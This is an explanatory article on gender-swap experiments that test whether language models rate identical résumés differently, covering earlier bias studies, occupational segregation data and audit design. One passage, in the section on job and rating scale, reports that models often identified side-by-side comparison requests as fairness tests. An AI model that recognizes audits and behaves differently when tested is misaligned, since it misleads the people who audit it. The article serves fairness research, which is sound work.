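# How a candidate's stated gender changes the ratings that large language models give identical professional profiles, by occupation

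## What does it mean for a model to rate the same candidate differently by gender?

Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can score job applications, and researchers have tested whether the score depends on the candidate's gender. Suppose an employer asks a model to rate an engineer's résumé out of 5. With the name James at the top, the résumé gets a 4. The employer changes only the name, to Emily, and the model gives it a 3. The degree, past employers and years of experience are the same, so nothing in the candidate's record can explain the lower score. *FAIRE* (Wen, Patil and colleagues, 2025) used this kind of test, altering résumés slightly to suggest a different gender or race and then having models score or rank them.

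Employers already use AI to select applicants, and applicants use it to apply, according to the Spanish science media centre SMC España (*El uso de la IA en procesos de selección reproduce desigualdades*, 2026). Nearly all of the largest US companies use Workday's screening software, and in June 2026 a federal judge in California ruled that Workday must face class-action claims that the software's algorithms discriminated against Black applicants, women and older workers (Gao, Jiang and Yan, *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, 2026).

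The profile is the professional content of the résumé, without anything that reveals gender. The gender signal is whatever indicates the candidate's gender to the model. Here it is a first name, but it can also be a pronoun, a gender field or a line about a women's engineering society. A gender-swap experiment presents the same profile with a male signal and with a female signal, and changes nothing else. The gender gap is the score with the female signal minus the score with the male signal, so a positive gap favours women. For Emily and James the gap is 3 − 4 = −1, which favours James.

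Some experiments also record a baseline score, the rating of the original profile before the researchers add a male or female signal. They then report each version as a difference from baseline. Writing F, M and B for the female, male and baseline scores, the gap follows by subtraction, and the baseline drops out:

(F − B) − (M − B) = F − M

Gao and colleagues subtract in the opposite order, male minus female. They report +1.92 percentage points for OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo, a May 2023 model that favoured men, so its gender gap as defined here is −1.92.

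### How a language model scores a résumé

A large language model is a program trained on a large amount of text to estimate which word, or fragment of a word, is likely to come next in a passage. Its developers then train it further to follow instructions and decline some requests, a stage called post-training. Older screening software needed a set of past applicants whom people had already rated. Gaebler, Goel and colleagues explain in *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* that a language model needs only a written description of the task, which makes it easy to use and hard to predict.

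That written description is the prompt. Gaebler and colleagues built one for teaching jobs at a large public school district in Texas. It contained the job requirements, the applicant's résumé and a transcript of the applicant's recorded interview answers. The researchers asked the model to summarise the applicant's qualifications, rate their experience, professionalism and fit from 1 to 5, and then give an overall recommendation from 1 ("definitely do not hire") to 5 ("definitely hire"). They used only the overall recommendation in their main analysis, but asked for the rest because models tend to produce better answers when they write out some reasoning first.

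The same prompt can produce different scores on different runs because the software usually draws each word at random, according to probabilities the model has computed. Suppose the model gives James a 20% chance of scoring 3, 70% of scoring 4 and 10% of scoring 5, while Emily's chances are 25%, 70% and 5%. Over many runs James will average 3.9 and Emily 3.8, a gender gap of −0.1. But if each is scored only once, they will tie about 55% of the time, James will score higher 27% of the time and Emily nearly 19%. A single pair of scores is therefore very weak evidence of a gender gap. Prompts that ask for a written summary add more variation, since different wording early on can lead the model to a different score at the end.

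A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. At zero, the software always takes the most probable word. Gao and colleagues used this setting so that the same request would always give the same answer. However, it can hide small differences in the probabilities. With the probabilities above, James and Emily would both receive a 4 every time. The same small difference could still turn a 4 into a 3 on another résumé where the two scores were almost equally likely.

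### The résumé audit

Economists had trouble measuring discrimination in hiring long before language models existed. Surveys show that groups of workers fare differently, but employers see things about applicants that surveys leave out, so two people who look alike in the data may have looked quite different to the person hiring. One remedy was to send matched pairs of trained actors to real interviews. *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?* (Bertrand and Mullainathan, 2004) describes the weaknesses of that method. The actors in a pair still differ despite their training, and actors who know the purpose of a study can unintentionally influence its result.

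Instead, they sent only résumés. They took real ones from job-search websites, altered them enough to create fictitious applicants, and sent nearly 5,000 in reply to more than 1,300 newspaper advertisements in Boston and Chicago in 2001 and 2002. They randomly gave each résumé either a distinctively white name, such as Emily Walsh or Greg Baker, or a distinctively African-American one, such as Lakisha Washington or Jamal Jones. Employers called back 9.65% of the applicants with white names and 6.45% of those with African-American names. A white name raised the callback rate about as much as eight more years of experience. Because the names were assigned at random, the applicants' records could not explain the gap.

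The experiment measured the effect of a name, which is slightly different from the effect of race. Some employers may not have inferred race from the name, and a name can also suggest social class, though Bertrand and Mullainathan found little sign that class explained their result. The experiment provides little evidence about gender. The researchers used women's names almost exclusively for administrative and clerical jobs to raise the callback rate, so they could compare the sexes only in sales. Women applying for sales jobs received somewhat more callbacks than men, but the difference was too small to distinguish from chance.

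Kline, Rose and Walters (2022), in *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*, repeated the exercise on a much larger scale and varied gender throughout. They sent 83,643 applications for entry-level jobs to 108 of the largest US companies, sampling up to 125 jobs per company, each in a different county. Distinctively Black names lowered the chance of hearing from an employer by 2.1 percentage points. The average gender gap was 0.02 points in favour of women, and the estimate was precise enough to rule out an average gap much larger than 0.6 points in either direction.

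That average of zero concealed wide differences between companies. The gender gap had a standard deviation of 2.7 points across companies, after the researchers removed the spread that chance alone would produce. The distribution was roughly symmetrical, so the companies that favoured men and those that favoured women cancelled out. Clothing stores tended to favour women, and wholesalers of durable goods tended to favour men. Industry accounted for about half of the variation between companies, while job titles explained nothing detectable beyond that once the company was known. It was harder to identify particular companies that discriminated. Under a strict statistical test, only a clothing retailer stood out as discriminating against men, and no company stood out as discriminating against women. An audit of a model could likewise miss a pattern of gender gaps if it looked only at the average.

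### From employers to models

A model starts each separate request afresh, so a researcher can submit one profile as James, as Emily and as James again, as many times as needed, changing only the name. A human employer would remember the first résumé and be suspicious of an identical one under another name. Bertrand and Mullainathan therefore varied the layout and content of the résumés they sent to each employer and relied on a large sample to average out those differences.

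Repeating the test reduces the error from random draws. In the example above, with a true gap of −0.1, a hundred runs under each name would still leave a margin of error of about 0.15 either way, which is wider than the gap. A thousand runs would cut the margin to about 0.05. An audit also needs many profiles, because repeated runs of one résumé don't show how the model rates others. Gao and colleagues, who modelled their test on that of Kline and colleagues, gave each of 13 models 48,048 pairs of profiles that differed in the candidate's gender, and asked for a yes-or-no decision on advancing each candidate to a telephone interview. No experiment on human recruiters has included nearly as many comparisons per decision-maker.

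Both kinds of audit are limited because they measure a step that comes before a job offer. A score is further from an offer than a callback is, because someone still has to decide what to do with the score.

### Gaps, group averages and stereotypes

The gender gap in ratings of identical profiles is easy to confuse with the difference in average scores between the real men and women who apply for a job. Gaebler and colleagues looked at both, starting by having GPT-3.5 rate 801 real applicants for the Texas teaching posts, two thirds of them women. The model gave women the top score of 5 more often than men, though the estimate was imprecise, and it gave women and men at least a 4 at nearly equal rates. The researchers could not tell from these figures alone whether the model favoured women or the women in this pool were better qualified.

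The researchers made a set of synthetic versions of each real candidate's application, changing names, pronouns and titles to suggest a woman or a man. Eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral, all in use by early 2024, rated the versions. The female versions scored moderately higher. Qualifications were the same across versions, so they could not explain the difference.

The two measurements can disagree. A model that gives identical profiles the same rating regardless of gender can still give women a lower average if the women in a particular pool have less experience. It may also mark down career breaks, which would hurt women as a group wherever more women than men have taken them, but changing the name on a profile from James to Emily would not reveal this. Legal audits often concern group outcomes. New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, requires a comparison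 of the rates at which a hiring tool selects people from each group, whatever the reason for any difference. A gender-swap experiment measures only the effect of the stated gender, but it separates that effect from other differences between candidates.

A model may also have a stereotyped association, which is a link in its language between a gender and a job or trait. For example, when asked for a story about an engineer, it may nearly always write about a man. This association might well lead the model to score Emily below James, but finding it doesn't show that the model does so. When writing the story, the model has to choose a gender with nothing to go on, whereas the résumé gives it the gender and several pages of better evidence about the candidate.

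### Occupational segregation

Women and men are spread unevenly across occupations, in a pattern that parallels stereotypes about jobs. Researchers call this uneven spread occupational segregation. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics' annual tables, which include *Percent distribution of employed people by occupation, age, and sex*, show that in 2025 women were 47.1% of all employed people, but 87.3% of registered nurses and 20.3% of software developers. These averages leave out October, when a government shutdown stopped data collection.

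| Occupation, United States, 2025 | Women as % of those employed |
|---|---|
| Registered nurses | 87.3 |
| Elementary and middle school teachers | 79.2 |
| Human resources workers | 78.3 |
| Secondary school teachers | 56.5 |
| Sales and related occupations | 47.4 |
| Civil engineers | 21.8 |
| Software developers | 20.3 |
| Mechanical engineers | 11.2 |

Broad occupational categories can combine jobs with very different shares of women. "Healthcare" includes surgeons, 25.9% of whom are women, as well as nurses. The near-even figure for sales combines cashiers, 68.5% of whom are women, with wholesale and manufacturing representatives, at 29.7%. An audit that reports one result for "healthcare" or "sales" may be averaging over jobs seen as men's work and jobs seen as women's work. The American Institute for Boys and Men (AIBM) also traced gender shares over fifty years and found that they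 had changed greatly in some occupations and hardly at all in others.

If a model's ratings followed the table, the gender gap would be positive for nurses and negative for software developers, and the average across all jobs could be near zero, much as it was among the companies Kline and colleagues tested. A model that favoured one gender regardless of occupation would show a gap of the same sign in every row.

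## What occupational gender stereotypes had already been found in model outputs?

Researchers had found stereotyped links between gender and occupation in language software years before employers could use ChatGPT to score résumés. The early studies tested how programs far simpler than today's models completed analogies, worked out whom a pronoun refers to, and guessed people's jobs from their biographies. More recent studies have had chatbots write résumés, suggest jobs and describe ideal candidates. In most of these tasks, the program has to supply information about the person that a real résumé would already state.

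### Analogies, pronouns and biographies

A word embedding represents each word as a list of numbers, and words that occur in similar contexts get similar lists. The differences between lists can capture relationships. Subtracting "woman" from "man" gives roughly the same result as subtracting "queen" from "king", so a program can complete "man is to king as woman is to..." by arithmetic. In *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016) replaced "king" with "computer programmer" and got "homemaker", using an embedding that Google had built from news articles.

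To see how common such results were, they generated 150 word pairs that differed in a similar way to "she" and "he", and showed each pair to ten crowd workers in the United States. For 29 of the pairs, including nurse and surgeon, at least half the workers thought the pair reflected a gender stereotype. The researchers also measured how far the words for occupations leaned towards "she" or "he". "Homemaker", "nurse" and "receptionist" leaned furthest towards "she", while "maestro" and "skipper" leaned furthest towards "he". These leanings had a correlation of 0.51 with the crowd workers' views of which jobs were stereotypically male or female (0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect match).

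Simple phrase counts would have linked "nurse" with men, because "male nurse" is several times more common than "female nurse". Writers tend to leave out what readers will assume. The embedding still placed "nurse" closer to "she", since it draws on all the contexts in which a word appears.

Bolukbasi and colleagues warned that a search engine using such an embedding might rank John's web page above Mary's in a search for computer science students, even if the pages were otherwise identical. This was a hypothetical example that they did not test. An embedding stores associations between words, which affect decisions about people only if someone builds a system that uses them.

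The second task, coreference resolution, is working out which words in a text refer to the same person. *Gender Bias in Coreference Resolution* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2018) introduced a test for this called WinoBias, with 3,160 sentences about people in 40 occupations. A sentence of this kind might read, "The developer thanked the librarian because she had found the missing manual." Here "she" must be the librarian, because the developer is thanking her for finding the manual. The answer should stay the same if "she" is changed to "he", but most librarians are women, so a program that relies on stereotypes may link "he" to the developer.

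All three programs tested did better when the correct answer matched the stereotype. The average difference was 21.1 points in F1, a score out of 100 that penalizes both wrong links and missed ones. The best program of the time, a neural network, scored 76.0 on sentences that matched the stereotype and 49.4 on sentences that went against it. Rudinger and colleagues (2018) independently built a similar test and found that the bias for each occupation correlated with employment statistics.

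WinoBias sentences are deliberately hard, with few clues other than their meaning. When Zhao and colleagues also swapped the genders in a standard collection of ordinary texts, the neural network's score fell only from 66.4 to 65.9. They concluded that programs often don't rely on gender when they have enough other evidence. Résumés usually contain a lot of such evidence.

De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues (2019), in *Bias in Bios*, studied a task closer to recruitment. They collected 397,340 online biographies of people in 28 occupations, removed the opening sentence that named each person's job, and trained programs to predict the job from the rest. In their example, Nancy Lee is a registered nurse. The remaining text covers only her graduation from Lehigh University in 1998 and her experience in areas such as weight-loss surgery, patient support and diabetes. The program should predict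 "nurse" from this text, which also reveals her gender through the words "she" and "Nancy".

The simplest program, which looked only at which words appeared in a biography, correctly identified 71% of the male surgeons and 54.5% of the female surgeons. Women were 14.6% of the surgeons in the test but only 11.6% of those the program recognised, so a recruiter who used it to find surgeons would have seen a group even more male than the profession. Across occupations, the larger the share of women in a job, the better the program recognised women in it relative to men, with a correlation of 0.85.

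These figures compare real women with real men, whose biographies may differ in more than their pronouns. After the researchers deleted first names, pronouns and titles and retrained the program, the gaps shrank, but the correlation was still 0.74. They also ran a test close to a gender-swap experiment, in which they removed first names, swapped male and female pronouns and titles, and left the rest of each biography unchanged. The simplest program then changed its answer for 5.5% of biographies, and the two more complex programs changed theirs for 12.2% and 4.6%. These percentages include any changes that went against the stereotype. Gender words alone could therefore alter a decision about a person, though for the great majority of people they did not.

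### One model, two tasks

In *The Silicon Ceiling*, Armstrong, Liu and colleagues (2024) had a November 2023 version of GPT-3.5 both score and write résumés. For the scoring study, they took one résumé for each of ten occupations, from mechanical engineer to administrative assistant, and changed only the name at the top. They used 32 names, half of them women's, divided equally among White, Black, Hispanic and Asian Americans. They asked the model for an overall rating, the likelihood of inviting the candidate to an interview, and the likelihood of hiring them, each on a scale from 1 to 100. Running every combination 50 times produced 48,000 scores.

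In the writing study, the researchers gave GPT-3.5 only a name and asked it to write that person's résumé, with up to three past jobs. They did this ten times for each of the 32 names. The table shows the female-minus-male differences calculated from the regression results.

| Names | Overall rating (points) | Interview (points) | Hiring (points) | Experience in written résumés (months) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
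| White | −0.23 | −0.28 | +0.18 | −16.3 |
| Black | −0.19 | −0.24 | −0.03 | −5.4 |
| Hispanic | −0.24 | −0.13 | +0.03 | −3.9 |
| Asian | −0.14 | −0.29 | −0.02 | +2.1 |

None of the gender gaps in scores reached 0.3 points out of 100. The regressions test the gap directly only for White names, and none of those three results was statistically significant, though the interview gap came close (p = 0.052). The 16-month difference in experience for White names was significant (p = 0.022). Armstrong and colleagues describe it as a difference between women and men in general, but their coefficients show a much smaller difference for Black and Hispanic names and a slight reversal for Asian names.

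Scores are measured in points and experience in months, so the differences can be compared only roughly, by dividing each by the spread of results that the regression left unexplained. By that measure, the largest gap in scores is about 0.06 standard deviations, and the difference in experience for White names is about 0.7. The researchers themselves concluded that the writing task revealed more and larger biases than the scoring task.

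The résumés that GPT-3.5 wrote also followed occupational stereotypes. The model gave most of the engineering and computing jobs to men, especially those with Asian names, and most of the administrative, business and retail jobs to women. None of the 320 résumés included a job in health care, so the study doesn't show how the model would have assigned nursing jobs.

It is less clear whether the scores followed occupational stereotypes. The researchers report that women scored higher than men only on the hiring question, and only in occupations where most workers are women. They based this on a chart of averages and did not test whether the gender gap differed between the two groups of occupations. They did find a statistically significant tendency for résumés for jobs held mostly by women to get lower scores, whichever name was on them. But each occupation had only one résumé, so this effect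 may just reflect which ten résumés they chose.

They had also hoped to use résumés headed "Anonymous" and "Anonymized" as a baseline, but they left both out of the analysis because the two headings produced quite different scores from each other.

### Younger women, older men

GPT-3.5 could give the people it wrote about any career, so the kinds of jobs it gave them might partly explain women's shorter experience. Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan (2025), in *Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models*, removed that possibility by specifying the occupation. In June 2024 they had GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, write 20 résumés for each of 32 names in each of 54 occupations, 34,560 in all. The names came from the study by Armstrong and colleagues. Each résumé had to include a date of birth, a graduation date and years of relevant experience.

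Within the same occupations, the women were on average 1.6 years younger than the men, had graduated 1.3 years more recently, and had 0.9 years less experience. The age difference did not depend on the particular names, since the men were still 1.3 years older when the researchers supplied no name and let the model choose the applicant's gender.

Most nurses are women, so the link between women and nursing reflects a real difference. The stereotype that working women are younger than working men does not, because US census data show no systematic age difference between them. Guilbeault and colleagues found the same distortion in online images and videos, and in older language models. In GPT-2 Large, which OpenAI released in 2019, the more strongly a social category such as "intern" or "chairman of the board" was associated with men, the more strongly it was associated with older age, with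 a correlation of 0.87 across 3,495 categories.

The researchers then had GPT-4o mini score the résumés it had written, from 1 to 100. Older applicants tended to score higher, and each additional year of age helped men about 0.04 points more than women, or 1.2 points over thirty years. Older men scored highest, but among young applicants women scored higher than men, so the result is not a general preference for men.

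Stanford's news article *Researchers uncover AI bias against older working women* says older men got the highest ratings even when their résumés were based on the same initial information as women's. That information was the instruction to write a résumé for a given occupation. The résumés themselves differed, so the study was not a gender-swap experiment, and the model may have rated some men higher because it had written them better careers. The analysis accounted for age, occupation and name, but not for everything else in the résumés.

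The experiment does show one way a stereotype can affect a score even when the scoring is unbiased. If one model writes a woman's résumé with a year less experience than a man's, a second model could score hers lower for the shorter experience while treating both genders identically. This is less likely when a real applicant supplies her own dates and asks the model only to improve the wording.

### Job suggestions and ideal candidates

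The most recent of these studies, *Gender Bias in Generative AI-assisted Recruitment Processes* (Ullasci, Rondina and colleagues, 2026), tested GPT-5 through the ChatGPT website in August and September 2025. The researchers wrote descriptions of 24 invented Italian graduates under 35, half of them women. Each description stated the person's gender, age, nationality, broad field and level of experience. The researchers asked GPT-5 to suggest a job and an industry for each graduate and to describe the person in three adjectives, and repeated the request three times.

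Of the 72 jobs the model suggested, six were in human resources, and five of those were suggested for women. Nine were in operations, technical work or manufacturing, and six of those were suggested for men. If gender had no effect, differences at least this large across the job categories would still arise about 27% of the time, so the researchers could not conclude that gender affected the suggestions. The result for industries was similar (p = 0.38). But with so few suggestions, the test could easily have missed a moderate effect.

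The adjectives differed more clearly (p = 0.002). GPT-5 used words about relationships and emotions, such as "empathetic" and "supportive", 27 times for women and 11 times for men. It used words about leadership, such as "influential" and "ambitious", 25 times for men and 13 times for women. The analysis treated three answers about the same graduate as three independent observations, which makes differences look more certain than they are.

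In a second paper, *Gender bias and propagation of stereotypes in GenAI-assisted recruitment* (2026), the same researchers reversed the task. They collected 114 real job advertisements in Italy from LinkedIn, six for each of 19 job titles, and asked GPT-5 to describe the ideal candidate for each advertisement, including the candidate's gender. It made 81 of the candidates men (71%) and 33 women. Every ideal candidate for a job in human resources was a woman, and every one for a job in operations, technical work or manufacturing was a man. GPT-5 also drew a portrait of each candidate, showing 26 of the 33 women smiling but only 22 of the 81 men.

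The researchers concluded that the model amplifies the biases in its training data, but the study's design may have exaggerated the figures. The prompt offered only "Female" or "Male", with no way to answer that gender was irrelevant. If a model has learned that 78% of human resources workers are women, which is about the US figure, and always gives the likelier gender, it will answer "Female" for all of them. The 71% is also hard to interpret, because the researchers compared it with an even split between men and women rather than with the real share of men in those 19 jobs.

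### Why a stereotype need not change a rating

A model that always makes the ideal human resources candidate a woman won't necessarily rate a man lower for the job. As with the story about an engineer, inventing a person and rating one are different tasks. The gender of an invented nurse depends on P(woman | nurse), the probability that a nurse is a woman, while the rating of a particular nurse depends on E(quality | résumé, gender), how good the model expects that person to be at the job. The probability can be very high even when the expected quality is the same for men and women with the same résumé.

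Suppose David and Sarah have identical nursing degrees and ten years' experience on the same kind of ward. A model could write every nurse as a woman and still rate both of them 4 out of 5. Knowing that few men are nurses would help the model predict David's job if his résumé left it out. But his résumé states his job, so the small number of male nurses gives no further evidence about whether he is a nurse or how good he is at the job.

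David could still get a lower rating if the model had also learned to associate women with being better at nursing. Counting how often a model writes nurses as women does not measure that separate association. The adjectives GPT-5 chose for the Italian graduates are more relevant, since "empathetic" might count in a nurse's favour, but the researchers did not ask the model to score anyone.

The existing evidence is mixed on whether a candidate's stated gender will change a model's ratings. GPT-3.5 wrote clearly different careers for some men and women but then scored identical résumés almost equally. In *Bias in Bios*, however, swapping the pronouns in a biography changed some of the occupations that the programs predicted, so a gender signal can affect a decision even when the rest of the text stays the same.

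Researchers would need a gender-swap experiment on nursing résumés to find out what happens to David, with several names for each gender in case the result depended on one name. If the male versions scored reliably lower, that would establish a gender gap in nursing, but it would not yet connect the gap to the stereotype, because the model might favour women in every job. To test that connection, researchers would need to repeat the experiment in many occupations and measure how often the same model writes workers in each occupation as women. If the stereotype carries over into ratings, the gap should favour women more in occupations where the model more often does so.

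## How is a gender-swap rating experiment designed?

To test whether a model rates David below Sarah for a nursing job, a researcher has to choose the résumés, a way to signal the candidate's gender, a prompt and the number of ratings to collect. Each choice can hide a gender gap or produce a gap that has another cause.

### Profiles

Real résumés have the uneven formatting and odd job titles that a hiring tool would face in practice, but they also contain traces of their owners' gender. If a nurse's résumé mentions maternity leave and a researcher changes the name to David, the model may lower its rating because of the mismatch alone. Gaebler and colleagues, who used real applications for teaching jobs in Texas, therefore replaced mentions of a spouse or of being a parent with fixed placeholders. But even after they removed names, pronouns, titles and colleges, a simple statistical program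 predicted applicants' gender from the remaining text about as well as before.

Invented résumés have no details left over from a real person. *Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026), which tested 18 models on hiring in Singapore, used résumés written by a language model so that the candidates would be comparable. But these résumés may be tidier and more alike than real ones, so a gap measured on them may not match the gap real applicants would face.

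### The gender signal

First names are the most common signal of gender, and nearly every real résumé has one, but a name also suggests race, social class and age. If the women in an experiment are called Madison and Chloe and the men Gary and Keith, the experiment compares young women with middle-aged men. Researchers can reduce the problem by matching the names in each pair for race and decade of birth, and by using many pairs. Using many pairs helps only if the names don't all differ in the same way, for example if the women's names aren't consistently younger than the men's. *Can AI Judge You?* (2026) used 40 male and 40 female names for each of five racial and ethnic groups.

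A stated gender field, such as "Gender: female", carries less extra information, but few applicants include one, and it draws attention to gender. *What's in a Name?* (2024) reported that GPT-4 often refused to answer questions about a hypothetical person when the prompt stated the person's race or gender outright.

The way a profile indicates gender can change the result. Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo (2026), in *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 and other models of that period on 120 real résumés. They used common male and female names in one experiment, and gender-neutral names followed by "(she/her)", "(he/him)" or "(they/them)" in another. The models rated women as more qualified in both, but the gap was wider with pronouns. Most of the models also recommended lower pay for women, and for Mistral and the smallest Llama 2, the pay gap was about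 twice as large with pronouns as with names.

Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026), in *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, compared ways of signalling gender on a much larger scale, though for advice rather than hiring. They sent 14.8 million prompts about health, salaries and the law to three models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.2, and signalled the user's gender by name, by a stated label or by an earlier conversation. For eight of the nine combinations of model and topic, at least two signals produced clear gender gaps in opposite directions. Names never produced a gap in the opposite direction from most signals, but the researchers used three separate lists of names, which made that agreement more likely.

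Adding a line of experience is riskier because it changes the content of the profile. Membership of a women's engineering society reveals gender, but it also shows commitment to engineering, which a model could reasonably reward. Karvonen and Marks (2025) faced this problem in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, where they signalled race through membership of a college's alumni network. They chose colleges of similar standing in the same cities, but acknowledged that a college might still signal prestige as well as race. For gender, both versions of a profile can sometimes list the same activity, as with "captain, women's rugby team" and "captain, men's rugby team".

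A first name alone can't reliably identify a candidate as non-binary, so non-binary candidates need a different signal. Gaebler and colleagues left them out for this reason and because too few of their applicants referred to themselves in the third person for pronouns to serve as the signal, according to the *Supplemental Material for "Auditing large language models for race & gender disparities"*. Listing pronouns after a gender-neutral name is a workable alternative. The fair comparison is then between "Riley (they/them)", "Riley (she/her)" and "Riley (he/him)". Comparing "Riley (they/them)" with "Emily" would mix the effect of being non-binary with the effect of listing pronouns at all.

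When Gerszberg and colleagues made the fair comparison, non-binary candidates generally received the highest ratings for qualifications, but hiring decisions showed no consistent pattern. The researchers suggested that the models might not have understood "they/them". One way to check is to ask the model for the candidate's gender in a separate request. Gaebler and colleagues did this for their male and female versions, and the answers matched the intended gender in most cases.

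### The job and the rating scale

A prompt that names only a job title may understate the gender gap. In 2025, Karvonen and Marks tested models including GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, always instructing them not to discriminate. With simple prompts, the models showed little bias. When the researchers added a company's name, location and description of its culture, or told the models to accept only the top 10% of candidates, racial and gender gaps appeared, with interview rates differing by up to 12%. The gender gaps favoured women.

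A coarse rating scale can hide a small gender preference, for example when a model gives almost every profile 4 out of 5. A finer scale makes small preferences easier to detect. A rubric that defines each score makes the ratings easier to interpret, though the result then applies to that rubric.

The choice of question can also change which gender the models appear to favour. Gerszberg and colleagues asked models to rate how qualified each candidate was from 1 to 10, whether to hire them, and what to pay them. Across all the models, women were 14.46% more likely to be hired than men with identical résumés, yet most of the models offered women less money.

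Models are also less likely to recognize the test when they rate one profile at a time than when they compare candidates side by side. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, asked five recent models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, to describe the purpose of requests they had received. The models described 89% of the requests that showed one profile under four names as tests of fairness or bias, but none of the single-profile requests.

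### Runs, temperature and refusals

Repeated runs show how much of a difference is random. At the models' default temperatures, Gaebler and colleagues found that ratings of the same applicant varied by around 0.5 points on their five-point scale. Setting the temperature to zero reduces this variation but may not remove it. Vohra and Ravikiran used zero but warn that two of the services they used still added randomness they could not control. The default temperature is probably closer to what an employer would use.

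A model may also refuse to rate a candidate or answer without giving a usable score. This happened in fewer than 2% of cases for ten of the eleven models that Gaebler and colleagues tested. The eleventh, Mistral's Mixtral 8x7B, failed in 25.7% of cases, and its failure rate was 1.5 percentage points higher for women than for men. If the missing women would have scored below average, leaving them out makes the gender gap look more favourable to women than it is.

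Gerszberg and colleagues resubmitted refused prompts until they got an answer. This avoids missing ratings but leaves refusals out of the results, so an audit should also report the refusal rate for each gender.

### A specimen design

The following design is small enough for one researcher to run.

| Choice | Specimen |
|---|---|
| Occupations | 6: human resources specialist, software developer, primary school teacher, registered nurse, sales representative, mechanical engineer |
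| Profiles | 20 real résumés per occupation, 120 in all |
| Gender signal | 10 pairs of male and female first names, matched for race and decade of birth |
| Prompt | One full job description per occupation, and a score from 1 to 5 with a definition of each score |
| Runs | 5 for each profile and name, at the default temperature |

The experiment collects 12,000 ratings (6 occupations × 20 profiles × 10 name pairs × 2 genders × 5 runs). Rating each original profile five times without a name, to get a baseline score, adds 600. To include non-binary candidates, the researcher could add ten gender-neutral names, each with three sets of pronouns, for another 18,000 ratings (120 profiles × 10 names × 3 sets of pronouns × 5 runs).

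Every profile has to appear under every name, because otherwise differences between profiles can look like effects of the names. Vohra and Ravikiran ran into this problem in a side experiment on prompt wording. Their rule for assigning names gave Black names to weaker applications, and Black candidates appeared to score 0.32 points lower under one wording. When the researchers compared candidates on the same applications, the difference was 0.01. The same problem could easily produce a false gender gap. Using the same ten name pairs in every occupation also makes the occupations easier to compare. If the model gives lower ratings to profiles with the name Keith, for example, this affects all six occupations and largely cancels out in comparisons between them.

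For each occupation, the design produces 1,000 pairs of female and male scores, 50 from each of 20 résumés. If one nurse's résumé lists work on a maternity ward and the model rates it higher under a woman's name, all 50 of its pairs will reflect that preference. Running the same résumé another 50 times would measure the preference more precisely, but it wouldn't show how the model rates other nurses.

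Some assumed numbers show how much this matters. Let the true gender gap vary between profiles with a standard deviation of 0.2 points, and let each score vary between runs with a standard deviation of 0.5, in line with the Texas experiment. Ignoring differences between names, the variance of the average gap in one occupation is

0.2²/20 + (2 × 0.5²)/1,000 = 0.002 + 0.0005 = 0.0025

The standard error is the square root, 0.05, which gives a margin of error of about 0.1 points either way. Treating all 1,000 pairs as independent would give a standard error of only 0.023, and a researcher might then report a gap that was due only to the choice of these 20 profiles. Doubling the number of runs would reduce the true standard error from 0.05 to 0.047. Doubling the number of profiles would reduce it to 0.035 and require the same number of ratings.

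Survey statisticians measure the information lost when pairs share a profile with the design effect, 1 + ρ(n − 1), where n is the number of pairs from each profile and ρ is the share of the variation that those pairs have in common. *GYROval* (2026), a test of cultural values in language models, credits the formula to Kish. With n = 50 and ρ = 0.04/0.54, the design effect is about 4.6, so the 1,000 pairs give about as much information as 216 independent ones.

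The simplest solution is to average the 50 pairs for each profile and analyse the 20 averages. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) similarly recommends analysing the paired difference for each item, and says that treating every response as a separate participant is pseudoreplication.

Even when analysed correctly, the example experiment has limited statistical power to compare occupations. The margin of error for the difference between two of them, such as nursing and engineering, is about 0.14 points. Halving that margin would take about 80 profiles per occupation.

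A researcher who finds no gap should also check that the experiment could have detected one. Vohra and Ravikiran added artificial differences of known size to their medical triage data. They estimated a difference of 0.50 as 0.48, but could not distinguish differences of 0.05 or 0.10 from zero.

The size of the rating gap is a better measure to report than one based only on statistical significance. Gerszberg and colleagues defined bias as one minus the p-value, averaged over each pair of genders. If a real gap exists, however small, that number tends towards its maximum as the researcher collects more ratings.

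### The Texas teaching applications

Gaebler and colleagues used far more profiles than the specimen, but for only one occupation. They obtained 1,373 profiles through a public records request and used the 801 that had both a résumé and a video interview. They made eight versions of each, one for every combination of two genders and four racial groups (Asian, Black, Hispanic and White), which gave each model 6,408 applications to rate.

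The researchers drew 100,000 first and last names from North Carolina's voter records and trained a statistical program to predict race and gender from them. They kept the 20 full names that most strongly signalled each group, and changed titles and pronouns to match. They also replaced each applicant's college, because the original might have been a women's college or a historically Black one. They chose the replacement at random from three similar Texas universities, regardless of the applicant's race or gender.

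The published version, *Auditing large language models for race & gender disparities* (2025), covers eleven models available in July 2024, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. These models slightly favoured women, as did the eight in the first version. The paper's charts show gender gaps of up to roughly 0.2 standard deviations, or about 0.15 points, since most scores were 3, 4 or 5. If the school district had hired everyone above a given score, women's hiring rate would have been a few percentage points higher than men's at most cut-offs, with the largest differences at the highest ones. The specimen design has a margin of error of 0.1 points per occupation, so it could miss many gaps of this size.

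The researchers repeated the experiment with several changes, using only GPT-3.5, whose gaps had been about average:

- They reworded the prompt four times by having GPT-4 translate it into another language and back.
- They stopped asking for a written summary before the scores.
- They left out the interview transcripts.
- They replaced the Texas district with a mostly White one in West Virginia.
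- They told the model to follow federal guidelines against discrimination.

The gap favouring women persisted each time and varied only slightly more than expected by chance. In a separate analysis, individual names had only small effects beyond the gender and race they signalled. These checks make it unlikely that the gap came from one prompt or a few unusual names, though they provide less evidence about the other ten models.

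Gaebler and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to other jobs or applicant pools, and note that some studies have found gaps in the opposite direction. Since most American schoolteachers are women, the result also doesn't show whether the models favour women in all jobs or only in jobs held mostly by women.

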